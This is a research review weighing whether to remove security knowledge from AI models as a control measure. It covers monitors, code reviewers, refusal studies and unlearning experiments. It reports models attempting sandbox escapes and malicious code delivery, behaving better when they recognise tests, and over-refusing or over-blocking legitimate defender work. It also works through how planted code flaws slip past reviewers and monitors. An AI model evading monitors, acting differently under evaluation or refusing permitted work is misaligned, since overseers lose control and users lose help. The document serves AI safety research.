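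The researchers acknowledge they can't exclude a simpler explanation, known as a ceiling effect. The agent already succeeded in 77.8% of runs without the guidance, so it had little room to improve. Harder challenges would help separate the two explanations, because an agent that often fails without guidance has more to gain from it.

Extra guidance may also have done some harm. On one challenge, the agent succeeded in two of three runs with the procedure and templates, but in only one of three with the full set of guidance. The lessons from earlier attempts seem to have led it to choose an unsuitable method, though three runs of each are too few to prove much.

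The experiment is only indirect evidence about removal because Sonnet 4.5 had already learned a good deal about security in training. A filtered model might gain far more from the same guidance, as the filtered biology models did when researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. A better test would compare how much the guidance improves a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

If tool feedback does substitute for knowledge, a programming model is well placed to make up for what a filter removed, because its job requires tools that run code and report errors. But trial and error is risky for a model that has to avoid detection. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of detecting each failed attempt, independently of the others. A knowledgeable model that fails twice before succeeding would have an 81% chance (0.9²) of getting through those failures undetected, compared with 12% (0.9²⁰) for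 a model that has to fail 20 times.

Removing security knowledge could strengthen control even if it only slowed the model down, as long as a monitor was watching and could recognise a failed attack. In the 180 runs, the only consequence of failure for the agent was lost time. The experiment may therefore understate how much written knowledge would help a monitored model.

### Ability and inclination

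Removing knowledge changes what a model can do, which is separate from whether it will do harm when it has the chance. UK AISI says the latter is significantly harder to test.

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic came close to separating the effect of a model's willingness to misbehave from the effect of its security knowledge. It further trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which the model could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its task, behaving worse than it had before the extra training. The training presumably left its security knowledge much the same, so the change was mainly in what it was willing to do. Because another model simulated the computer systems, the experiment shows what the model attempted but provides little evidence about whether it would have succeeded.

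After the July incident, UK AISI used the same kind of simulation to compare eight models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed each model in 100 scenarios where it had to solve a security challenge and had already failed several times. They counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the challenge. When a model didn't try, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

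| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
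| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Obstacles held GPT-5.5 back, and removing security knowledge would add similar ones, but the protection would last only as long as the obstacles did. Järviniemi and colleagues think obstacles may partly explain why attacks became more common as OpenAI's models grew more capable, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This supports removal to some extent, since it suggests that less capable models attack less. But the obstacles weren't necessarily gaps in security knowledge. In one published example, Mythos 5 held back because it couldn't register the online accounts it needed.

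Results from Claude models suggest that a model's inclination to cause harm can matter more than its ability. Opus 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits, yet it tried to deliver malicious code much less often. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Exploit skill can't explain this order, because Mythos 5.1 was the best of the three at developing exploits. Opus 5's rate was only 1% in another simulation, so these rates depend heavily on the scenario.

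Telling the model not to attack had a large effect too. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the July incident and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to resume its task. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, the model still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). The instruction reduced attacks without removing any of the model's knowledge, but a developer could hardly rely on an instruction that fails that often.

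Measurements of inclination have a serious weakness because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that UK AISI might be testing its alignment, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. UK AISI therefore can't tell whether those models have better inclinations or are better at recognising tests. Anthropic thinks changes in training may account for some of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

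This uncertainty is the best argument for also reducing ability, because a model that truly can't build an exploit can't use one, however it behaves in tests.

Removing security knowledge protects much less against sabotage than against breaking out. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. The models were capable programmers with code to write, so they could presumably have introduced a damaging error if they had been inclined to. They would have had much the same opportunity without their security knowledge.

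## Do monitors and code reviewers need to understand attacks?

A model with permission to change code can sabotage it with little security knowledge, so the company depends on its monitors and reviewers to notice. Whether they need to understand attacks depends on how fine a distinction they have to draw. Published experiments suggest that a model can recognise a subject with almost no knowledge of it, but needs more knowledge to tell a dangerous case from a similar-looking harmless one. Catching planted flaws usually requires this finer distinction, since they look much like code written in good faith. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments removed security knowledge from a reviewer and counted the flaws it then missed.

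### Two views of what a reviewer needs

The argument for letting reviewers keep their knowledge of attacks is that a competent saboteur will make a flaw look ordinary. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain kind of input can be dangerous has no reason to question the line of code that accepts it.

Recognising a harmful act can take less knowledge than committing it. A code reviewer can notice that a new function doesn't check the user's permission when every other function in the file does, without knowing how to exploit the missing check. Some monitoring takes hardly any security knowledge. If a model that was asked to fix a chart opens a file of passwords, a monitor can flag that as suspicious even if it knows almost nothing about hacking.

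Claude Opus 5 is some evidence for the reply, because it nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. However, it had presumably been trained on a lot of text about security.

### Recognising an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which had learned almost no medicine, provide a more direct test. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model that had seen blanks in place of medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents filtered out did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

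The researchers think the first model did well because medical words were unfamiliar to it, so it only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. That is easier than judging what a text means. This would also explain why the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both subjects were unfamiliar to them.

A reviewer couldn't identify an attack just by noticing that code involves security, because a lot of legitimate code does too, including the code for every login page.

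Research on toxic language suggests the opposite. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic statements. It was also easier to make less toxic afterwards by adjusting its internal activity as it generated text.

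Rathi and Radford suggest that the two results differ because a model trained on clean text has still seen the words that toxic posts use. It therefore can't rely on unfamiliar vocabulary to spot toxic posts and has to judge how the words are used. Planted flaws seem closer to toxic language than to medicine, because they use the same commands as ordinary code. If so, a reviewer would benefit from having seen examples of attacks.

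### Keeping the knowledge and training the refusal

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, applied this idea to hazardous knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches it when to refuse. They tested it mainly on biology, in two stages:

1. They continued the pretraining of a finished model on 5,000 biology papers and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. A program scored each sentence in the papers by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation of organisms or to clinical medicine. It put a special token in front of the sentences that scored as most hazardous, about 40% of the total.
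2. They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each with its answer and the special token in front of the answer. For 500 of the same questions, they also included a version without the token, in which the model refuses. About 7,000 ordinary examples helped preserve its general abilities.

In normal use the token is absent, so the model refuses hazardous questions even though it has learned the answers. Lee and colleagues compared this method with RMU and with plain refusal training, which used the same refusals and ordinary examples but left out the hazardous answers. The table shows results in per cent for their main model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests and the rest from written answers.

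| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Hazardous questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

The WMDP-Bio scores can fall below 25%, the score expected from guessing, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The virology questions are harmless MMLU questions on topics close to the hazardous material, so they show how far a method's side effects spread.

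Plain refusal training suppressed the most hazardous knowledge but made the model refuse almost half of the harmless virology questions. RMU did less damage, but it made the model answer hazardous questions wrongly instead of refusing them. Wrong answers can still contain dangerous detail. At least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers and 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's.

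Lee and colleagues scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy it removed and the share of virology accuracy it kept. On the multiple-choice tests, Token Inoculation removed 77% and kept 90%, for a score of 0.83. RMU scored 0.69 and plain refusal training 0.42, but the score for plain refusal varied so much across its three runs that the size of that gap is uncertain.

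Token Inoculation had the best combined score on all five models tested. The main model kept 93% of its MMLU accuracy, but the smallest Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B each kept only about 78%. Trusted models are often small, so that loss could matter for a reviewer.

Token Inoculation would be a poor way to weaken an untrusted model, because the model keeps the knowledge. When the researchers supplied the token, the main model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly and refused none. They assume that the adversary is an outside user, not the model itself, and that only the company running the model can supply the token. The method is more relevant to reviewers, which need the knowledge. A company could supply the token whenever the model reviews code. Without the token, a model that refused three in ten harmless questions would be a frustrating reviewer, much as refusals frustrate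 human defenders.

### A harder case in computer security

Lee and colleagues also tested Token Inoculation on computer security, using the same main model. In their graphs, it again preserved more harmless knowledge of computer security, computer science and non-science subjects than the other methods did at the same level of accuracy on hazardous questions.

In biology, general Wikipedia text was enough to protect the model's other knowledge during the first stage. For security, they also needed 4,173 documents from the field that they had not marked as hazardous, plus nearly 3,000 harmless security questions in the second stage. They explain that harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, so the model would otherwise refuse too much. This is some evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate in security than in biology.

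Closely related text undermined CUT because the model relearned the unwanted knowledge from it. Token Inoculation doesn't have this problem because it doesn't try to make the model forget.

### Does a model refuse better if it knows more?

Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answer it is refusing to give. They found that harmless and hazardous questions overlap in the main model's internal representations. In a simplified map of those representations, 43% of the harmless virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After plain refusal training, the boundary between refusing and answering ran through the overlap, and the model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. After Token Inoculation, the boundary moved to the edge of the hazardous region, and the model refused 33.

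To measure precision, they defined

refusal selectivity = 1 − (share of virology questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused)

A model scores 0 if it refuses both kinds of question equally often and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. On the written answers in the table, Token Inoculation scores 0.66 (1 − 30.1 ÷ 87.9) and plain refusal training scores 0.49.

They then ran a randomised experiment to test whether knowledge makes the difference. They trained 25 models from the same partly trained model, five at each of five levels of knowledge. The levels ranged from 30% to 100% of the 2,000 hazardous questions having a correct answer. They kept the refusals, ordinary examples and training settings the same, and excluded one model whose refusal rates fell outside limits they had set.

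For each remaining model, they supplied the token to measure how much hazardous knowledge the model had kept, then removed the token to measure its selectivity. Models that had kept more knowledge tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match exactly). With 24 models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 1% of the time.

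This is good evidence that knowledge and selectivity are linked, but it doesn't fully establish that one causes the other. The researchers randomised the share of correct answers, but the 0.54 correlation is between selectivity and the knowledge each model ended up with, so something else that varied between training runs might have affected both. A second experiment with longer answers and 15 models strengthens the case for causation, because selectivity also rose with the randomised share itself (a correlation of 0.52).

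A more serious difficulty is that the less knowledgeable models had learned wrong answers, whereas a filtered model would have learned none. Wrong answers might confuse a model about related harmless questions where ignorance wouldn't, and Rathi and Radford's most thoroughly filtered model refused better than the unfiltered one. The two studies are compatible if a model can separate medicine from everything else without knowing the subject well, but can't separate dangerous virology from harmless virology that way.

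Neither study tested a reviewer. Deciding whether to refuse a question is a different task from finding what is wrong with another model's code, where nobody has asked for anything hazardous. Knowledge may matter even more for reviewing code, but a correlation measured on biology questions can't show how much more.

### What AI reviewers miss in real code

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning that a monitor could read. This makes it increasingly important to judge code and actions well.

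Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested AI reviewers on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They collected 89 unsafe ones, mostly by undoing or withholding all or part of a real security fix. For each, they decided in advance which flaw the reviewer had to name. They then compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own reviewer, PRGuard, on 31 of the pull requests.

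CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 but named the real flaw in only 16. In one case, it flagged how a page displayed secrets but missed that nothing checked who owned the data. This matters for AI control because whoever wrote the change could fix the reported problem and leave the real flaw in place. CodeRabbit's miss rate was 23% (7 of 31) if any block counts as a catch, and 48% (15 of 31) if it had to name the flaw.

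PRGuard, running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro, blocked 22 and named the real flaw in 22. The comparison favors PRGuard because an earlier version of it had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. On the other 19, both reviewers named the flaw in 12. Six of CodeRabbit's eight wrong diagnoses were also on flaws that PRGuard had discovered, so 48% is probably too high for flaws chosen more neutrally.

The failures seem to have depended as much on which code the reviewer examined as on its security knowledge. CodeRabbit named the flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in the files that the change touched, but in none of the seven where it was elsewhere in the project. Giving a coding agent free access to whole projects didn't solve the problem. The researchers ran it twice on each of three flaws that could be confirmed only by comparing the change with similar code elsewhere. It blocked the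 change in four of the six runs but never named the flaw. Choosing which code to compare may itself require security knowledge.

PRGuard also has a written knowledge base covering 21 kinds of flaw, which helps it decide where to look. Of the 19 flaws PRGuard hadn't discovered, the GPT-5.5 version named 14 with the knowledge base and 13 without it, and the DeepSeek version named 12 with it and 11 without. A difference of one flaw per model is too small to show that the knowledge base helped, and Chen, Wang and colleagues say their comparisons don't isolate its effect. Both models had also learned about security in training, so the experiment can't show how a reviewer without that knowledge would do.

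### How much security training adds to small models

If a developer's trusted model is small, it may know little about security even without any filtering. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, tested how much training could add. They trained a family of models called CyberPal 2.0, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, on security questions with detailed, step-by-step answers. The table compares each one with the ordinary released version of the same model, in per cent:

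| Parameters | Average on nine security tests | Matching reported flaws to their underlying weakness | Writing code without known insecure patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.2 → 72.7 | 50.0 → 81.2 | 79.5 → 71.6 |
| 8 billion | 65.9 → 80.4 | 63.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 70.9 |
| 14 billion | 69.6 → 81.8 | 70.5 → 86.0 | 76.0 → 69.8 |
| 20 billion | 70.9 → 80.3 | 69.0 → 87.4 | 69.4 → 65.9 |

The gains on the nine tests are large. The 8-billion-parameter CyberPal had a higher average score than an ordinary 120-billion-parameter model, which averaged 74.2%. On CyberMetric, a test of general security facts, scores rose or fell by less than 1.5 points, so the small models had evidently learned most of those facts already. They improved much more on tasks such as connecting a bug report to its cause. These results call for some caution because four of the nine tests came from an earlier project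 by some of the same researchers.

The trained models also wrote less secure code. Security training may not be the cause, since Levi and colleagues started from models that hadn't received the released versions' general training, some of which encourages safer answers. In *SecureVibe* (2026), by contrast, models practised writing secure code, which improved both their performance on new security tests and their ordinary programming.

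The choice of starting model can matter as much as the training. *Antares* (2026) cites several earlier security models as evidence that further training can transfer security knowledge to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Levi and colleagues ran four of those models on all nine of their tests, and each scored lower on average than Qwen3-8B, a general model with no special security training. A newer general model might therefore make a better reviewer than an older security model.

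Most of this evidence comes from security questions and written reports, not from code review. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies a task closer to a reviewer's, and reports that small models trained on material from larger ones matched or beat large commercial models at finding flaws in code. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) found that training helped three small models explain a flaw, but the prompts already contained the verdict and the evidence, so the models didn't have to find anything.

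High scores at finding flaws can also be misleading. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five small models to label code as vulnerable or safe. They used two kinds of safe example, unrelated code and the repaired version of the vulnerable code. The results for Qwen3-8B were typical:

| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in the test | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code wrongly flagged |
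|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated code | Unrelated code | 84% | 23% |
| Unrelated code | Repaired code | 97% | 94% |
| Repaired code | Repaired code | 72% | 62% |

The second row shows that the model flagged almost everything, whether or not the flaw was still there, so its results in the first row don't show that it is a useful reviewer. It was right 58% of the time, compared with about 57% if it had flagged every example. The model had apparently learned to recognize the kind of code that tends to have flaws, but not the flaws themselves. Training on repaired code helped only a little.

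Huang and colleagues also trained versions that had to write out their reasoning. For Qwen3-8B trained on unrelated code, this reduced false alarms on repaired code from 94% to 60%, but the model flagged only 63% of the vulnerable code. Writing out its reasoning mostly made the model flag less of both kinds of code, and did little to help it tell them apart.

Even the 23% false-positive rate in the first row would be hard to work with. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes at the company contain a planted flaw. A reviewer with the rates in that row would flag about 8 of those 10, along with about 226 changes with no planted flaw, and engineers would have to check all 234 to find the 8.

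## What do defenders and programmers lose when security help is withheld?

A model may fail to help with a security task because it lacks the knowledge, because its developer trained it to refuse, or because a safeguard classifier (a separate system that screens requests and answers) blocks the exchange. Removing security knowledge causes the first kind of failure, but most of the evidence on what defenders lose comes from models that still had the knowledge.

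That evidence applies only partly to removing knowledge. A refusal is visible, so a human defender can rephrase the request, try another model or do the work by hand. A model without the knowledge may instead give a wrong answer that looks right. A model that refuses to discuss an attack can also still use its knowledge of that attack when it writes or reviews code, which removal would prevent. In these respects, studies of refusals understate the loss from removal. They can also overstate it, because a cautious model refuses some tasks that need little knowledge of attacks.

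### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The requests went to three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%.

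Refusals were more common when a request contained certain words or stated that the student had permission:

| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| A security-sensitive word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A sign of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A sign of authorisation, in requests that also contain a security-sensitive word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

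The models refused requests containing a security-sensitive word 2.72 times as often as other requests. But the published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word, and that these account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The 50% in the last row is based on about ten requests, so it is unreliable.

The overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than security-sensitive words and signs of authorisation did. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals, and it scored 0.83 using a numerical summary of the request's meaning but 0.57 using only those words and signs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in substance, as defensive requests often do. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings safer) and 34.3% of requests about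 analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

This pattern probably applies to knowledge removal better than the percentages do. A data filter also has to sort text by how closely it resembles attack material, so a filter aimed at hacking would likely also remove a good deal of text about hardening and malware.

The finding about authorisation doesn't apply in the same way to a model that lacks security knowledge, since permission can't supply it. It would matter for a reviewer that keeps its knowledge, because its instructions will normally say that it is authorised to look for attacks. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers make them too. To test this, they rewrote refused requests without the authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if they resubmitted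 only requests that a model had already refused, the rate would almost certainly have fallen even with the authorisation left in, since models vary from one answer to the next.

The reported refusal rates are probably too high. A program counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and it found them in 50% of a sample of 200 answers. Three of the researchers checked the same answers by hand and found refusals in 35%. The study also counts every request as legitimate because of its source, which the models couldn't verify. One refused request was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

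Newer models refuse less often on their own. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% of sensitive but harmless requests across 16 policy areas. That test excluded the separate classifiers, which can block requests the model would have answered.

### Why Anthropic unblocked searches of source code

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows what users can lose when classifiers are strict. Its classifiers work in two stages. A small program monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to another language model, which helps decide whether to block it.

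Anthropic divides security work into four categories. It aims to block work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit development, because it can't yet reliably tell who is asking. The least restricted category, which it aims to allow, includes secure coding, log analysis and the study of malware.

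Low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, falls between these. Anthropic isn't very worried about this work but blocks a large fraction of it as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that it would block more harmless work.

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in February that blocking traffic in real time would create friction for legitimate users. Security researchers later complained about the restrictions in Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Ukrainian article *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026). One said that it rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, and another said that asking for secure code was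 enough to trigger the restrictions. These anecdotes don't show how often this happened, but they concern work that Anthropic had meant to allow.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the user still gets some help. The request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified (The Hacker News, 2026). Defenders therefore lose the difference in ability between the two models, which is large for finding flaws and small for many simpler tasks. If a developer instead removes the knowledge from a model, users have no such fallback unless the developer keeps a second model that still has it.

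In July, Anthropic relaxed one rule for Opus 5, allowing it to search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit generation, and searches of compiled programs, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Anthropic reasons that finding bugs in source code is a normal part of building secure software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. It concedes that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons. The distinction is also imperfect because attackers can read the source code of open-source software.

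Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, yet in its tests they caught nearly the same share of harmful examples. This suggests that most of Fable 5's interventions affected work that Anthropic was willing to allow. However, the 85% figure is a forecast from testing, and it doesn't measure how much useful work each intervention prevented.

The rule works for customers because many attackers lack their targets' source code. It would work badly inside an AI company, where the untrusted model does programming work and has access to the source code. Letting the model search that code for flaws would also let it search the company's own tools for weaknesses to exploit.

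A developer couldn't easily reproduce the rule by removing knowledge either. A classifier's decision can depend on what the model is working on, but much of the same knowledge helps a model recognise flaws in both source code and compiled programs. The exception is reverse engineering, which matters mainly when the source code is missing. A filter could target that skill with less harm to code review, although malware analysts would lose that help.

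### Does a model need security knowledge to write secure code?

Anthropic allowed searches of source code partly so that its customers would write safer software. Removing security knowledge might make their software less safe, as the critic in the early forum exchange feared.

Models make common security mistakes even with their knowledge intact. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers on AI and code and found that models often write insecure code that passes functional tests, which check only whether a program does its job. Repeatedly asking a model to refine its code can even add serious flaws. In one earlier experiment with real feature requests, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Current models are much better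 programmers, but these results don't suggest that programming skill automatically leads to secure code. The CyberPal results showed that extra security training doesn't guarantee it either.

A developer can also try to remove the insecure coding habits themselves. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) first trained CodeLlama-7B, a small programming model, on 1,916 samples of insecure code to make sure it had memorised them, then used unlearning to make it forget them. The samples covered eight programming languages and 50 kinds of weakness.

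The PROD method goes through the unwanted code token by token. At each step, it moves all of the unwanted token's probability to the other likely tokens, in proportion to their original probabilities. It then trains the model to match the new probabilities. The model learns to avoid the flawed line but keeps its other predictions about code.

Older unlearning methods have no such protection. When used to remove 100 whole files of copyrighted code, they achieved about 90% of the desired forgetting but reduced the model's programming ability by more than 60%. Some of the resulting models produced only line breaks or code with invalid syntax. The damage was worse when the model had to forget longer code, so the insecure samples, which were shorter, were easier to remove. For insecure code, PROD scored 0.704 and the best older method scored 0.245 on a measure of how often a method beat its rivals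 at both forgetting and programming.

The experiment removed flawed code and left the model's knowledge about security alone, so it doesn't test the critic's prediction. It does show that what a developer removes matters, because removing insecure examples could make a model's code safer, while removing everything about security would also remove the explanations of why those examples are insecure. That safety benefit is uncertain here, because half of the forgetting score measured only how far the new code differed from the old. The other half came from an automatic check for insecure lines.

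The loss of programming ability suggests that removing security knowledge after training is risky. Because exploits are code, using the older removal methods to make a model forget them might leave it bad at programming. The unlearning studies on WMDP-Cyber would probably not reveal this, since they mostly tested models on multiple-choice questions.

### Knowledge that agents have but don't use

In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what security knowledge does for a programmer. They studied three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same model, Qwen3.6. They chose Python tasks on which all three agents had written working but insecure code, then showed each agent the security tests its code had failed. The agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time without being told what kind it was.

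The agents then received new tasks prone to the same kind of flaw. In a new session, they introduced it 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier task, so fixing the flaw had almost no lasting effect. When the fix was still in the conversation, the rate fell from 36.7% to 13.9% on a close variant of the original task, but the agents did no better on a different task with the same kind of flaw.

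None of the agents saved a lesson without being asked, even though they had a memory feature. When the researchers asked for notes, nearly half referred to details of the particular task, and they helped mainly with variants of that task.

The researchers also gave different kinds of written security guidance to agents that had not seen an earlier fix. One was a well-known set of 218 secure-coding principles from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

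| Guidance in the prompt | Runs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for that class of code | 16.7% |
| What the code for this task must check | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds of guidance made a difference that chance couldn't easily explain. With only 27 tasks, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the general principles. Those principles directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 tasks, so gaps in coverage weren't the main reason for their weak effect. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents had the knowledge but didn't apply it where it was needed.

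This weakens the critic's argument somewhat. If a model often ignores its security knowledge when it writes code, removing that knowledge may harm the code's security less than one would expect. But the agents needed some knowledge to repair 85.7% of the flaws when given only a failed test, and perhaps to turn a restated principle into the right check. A filtered model might fail at both, but the experiment didn't test any.

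The same researchers then built a system, PRECEPT, that rewrites the principles automatically. It runs an agent on training tasks, identifies which principle was missing, unread or misapplied, and drafts a new version for that class of code. It keeps the revision only if the agent's code is more secure in fresh runs and still works. On new tasks, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure, up from 79.7% to 81.9% without help. "Secure" here means that the code passed tests for one particular kind of weakness.

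PRECEPT supports the forum author's view that secure coding and attacking require different knowledge. Its principles describe where code needs a check and what must be true there, and a programmer can follow them without knowing how to carry out the attack. A developer could give such principles to a filtered programming model. But PRECEPT learns from security tests that reproduce attacks, and someone has to supply those tests. The company would therefore have to keep knowledge of attacks somewhere, even if its programming model didn't need it.

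### How accidental flaws use up reviewers' time

An untrusted model that writes insecure code by accident also makes deliberate sabotage harder to catch, because reviewers spend some of their limited time on the accidental flaws. The volume of code is already a problem. Guo and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of proposed changes on GitHub first drafted by agents rose from 17% to more than 40% between March and September 2026. In popular projects, 58.2% of agent-written changes received no explicit review.

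The simple calculation at the start, in which filtering only the untrusted model could not backfire, left out these accidents. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a planted flaw and 90 contain an accidental one. An AI reviewer flags 80% of flawed changes and never flags a sound one, which is a generous assumption. Engineers have time to check 80 flags, and they can't tell from a flag whether the flaw was planted. As before, removing the untrusted model's security knowledge cuts the chance that a planted flaw works from 50% to 30%. All these figures are invented.

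| Untrusted model | Accidental flaws | Flags | Planted flaws missed | Harm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its knowledge | 90 | 80 | 20% | 10% |
| Filtered, no more accidents | 90 | 80 | 20% | 6% |
| Filtered, some more accidents | 110 | 96 | 33% | 10% |
| Filtered, many more accidents | 140 | 120 | 47% | 14% |

In the last row, the engineers can check only two thirds of the flags, so they miss more planted flaws even though the AI reviewer is as good as before. An increase from 90 to 110 accidental flaws is enough to cancel the benefit of removal. None of the coding experiments measured how many more flaws a filtered model would introduce, so it isn't known which row is closest to reality.

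A company could avoid the problem by hiring more engineers, or by using automatic security tests to catch accidental flaws before review, but it would still find sabotage harder to recognise. In the first row, one flawed change in ten is deliberate, and in the last row one in fifteen. An engineer who finds a flaw in a filtered model's code therefore has more reason to think it was accidental and to fix it without investigating the model.

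## Can one model keep the knowledge while another goes without?

A company could avoid much of the trade-off by removing security knowledge only from the untrusted model that writes the code and leaving it in the models that check it. Researchers have made pairs of models in which one lacks a subject the other knows, but the models were small and the missing subject was mostly biology. Anthropic and OpenAI instead leave security knowledge in their models and control which customers can use it.

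If the company's reviewer is a separate, smaller trusted model, the company can train the programmer on filtered text and the reviewer on unfiltered text. It would need a second version of the large model only if the small one reviewed poorly, or if the company also wanted to sell a strong security model to defenders.

### Three ways to make two versions

The obvious way is to train two models, one on all the text and one on text with the security material filtered out. This doubles the cost of the most expensive phase of training.

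SGTM confines a subject to parameters that the developer later deletes. One training run produces both versions, because the developer can keep a copy from just before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues tested that copy on biology, and it did poorly with their standard settings. Text labelled as biology could adjust only a tiny part of the network, which presumably left too little room to learn the subject. When they reserved more of the network for biology and let biology text adjust some shared parts as well, the copy became much better at biology, but more biology knowledge remained after the deletion.

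A third option is to train one filtered model and add the missing material later. Rathi and Radford expect this to be fairly cheap for a developer because filtering has most of its effect early in training. In their experiments, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. But those models were trained on the full text first, whereas a developer adding material back would start with the filtered text.

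Shilov and colleagues' fine-tuning test is more direct evidence. The model they had trained without biology articles needed 325 more training steps to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. The original training took 9,689 steps of the same size, so catching up added only about 3% to the training.

The table compares these results. Each percentage is the share of the original computing power that an ordinary model would need to predict biology text equally well.

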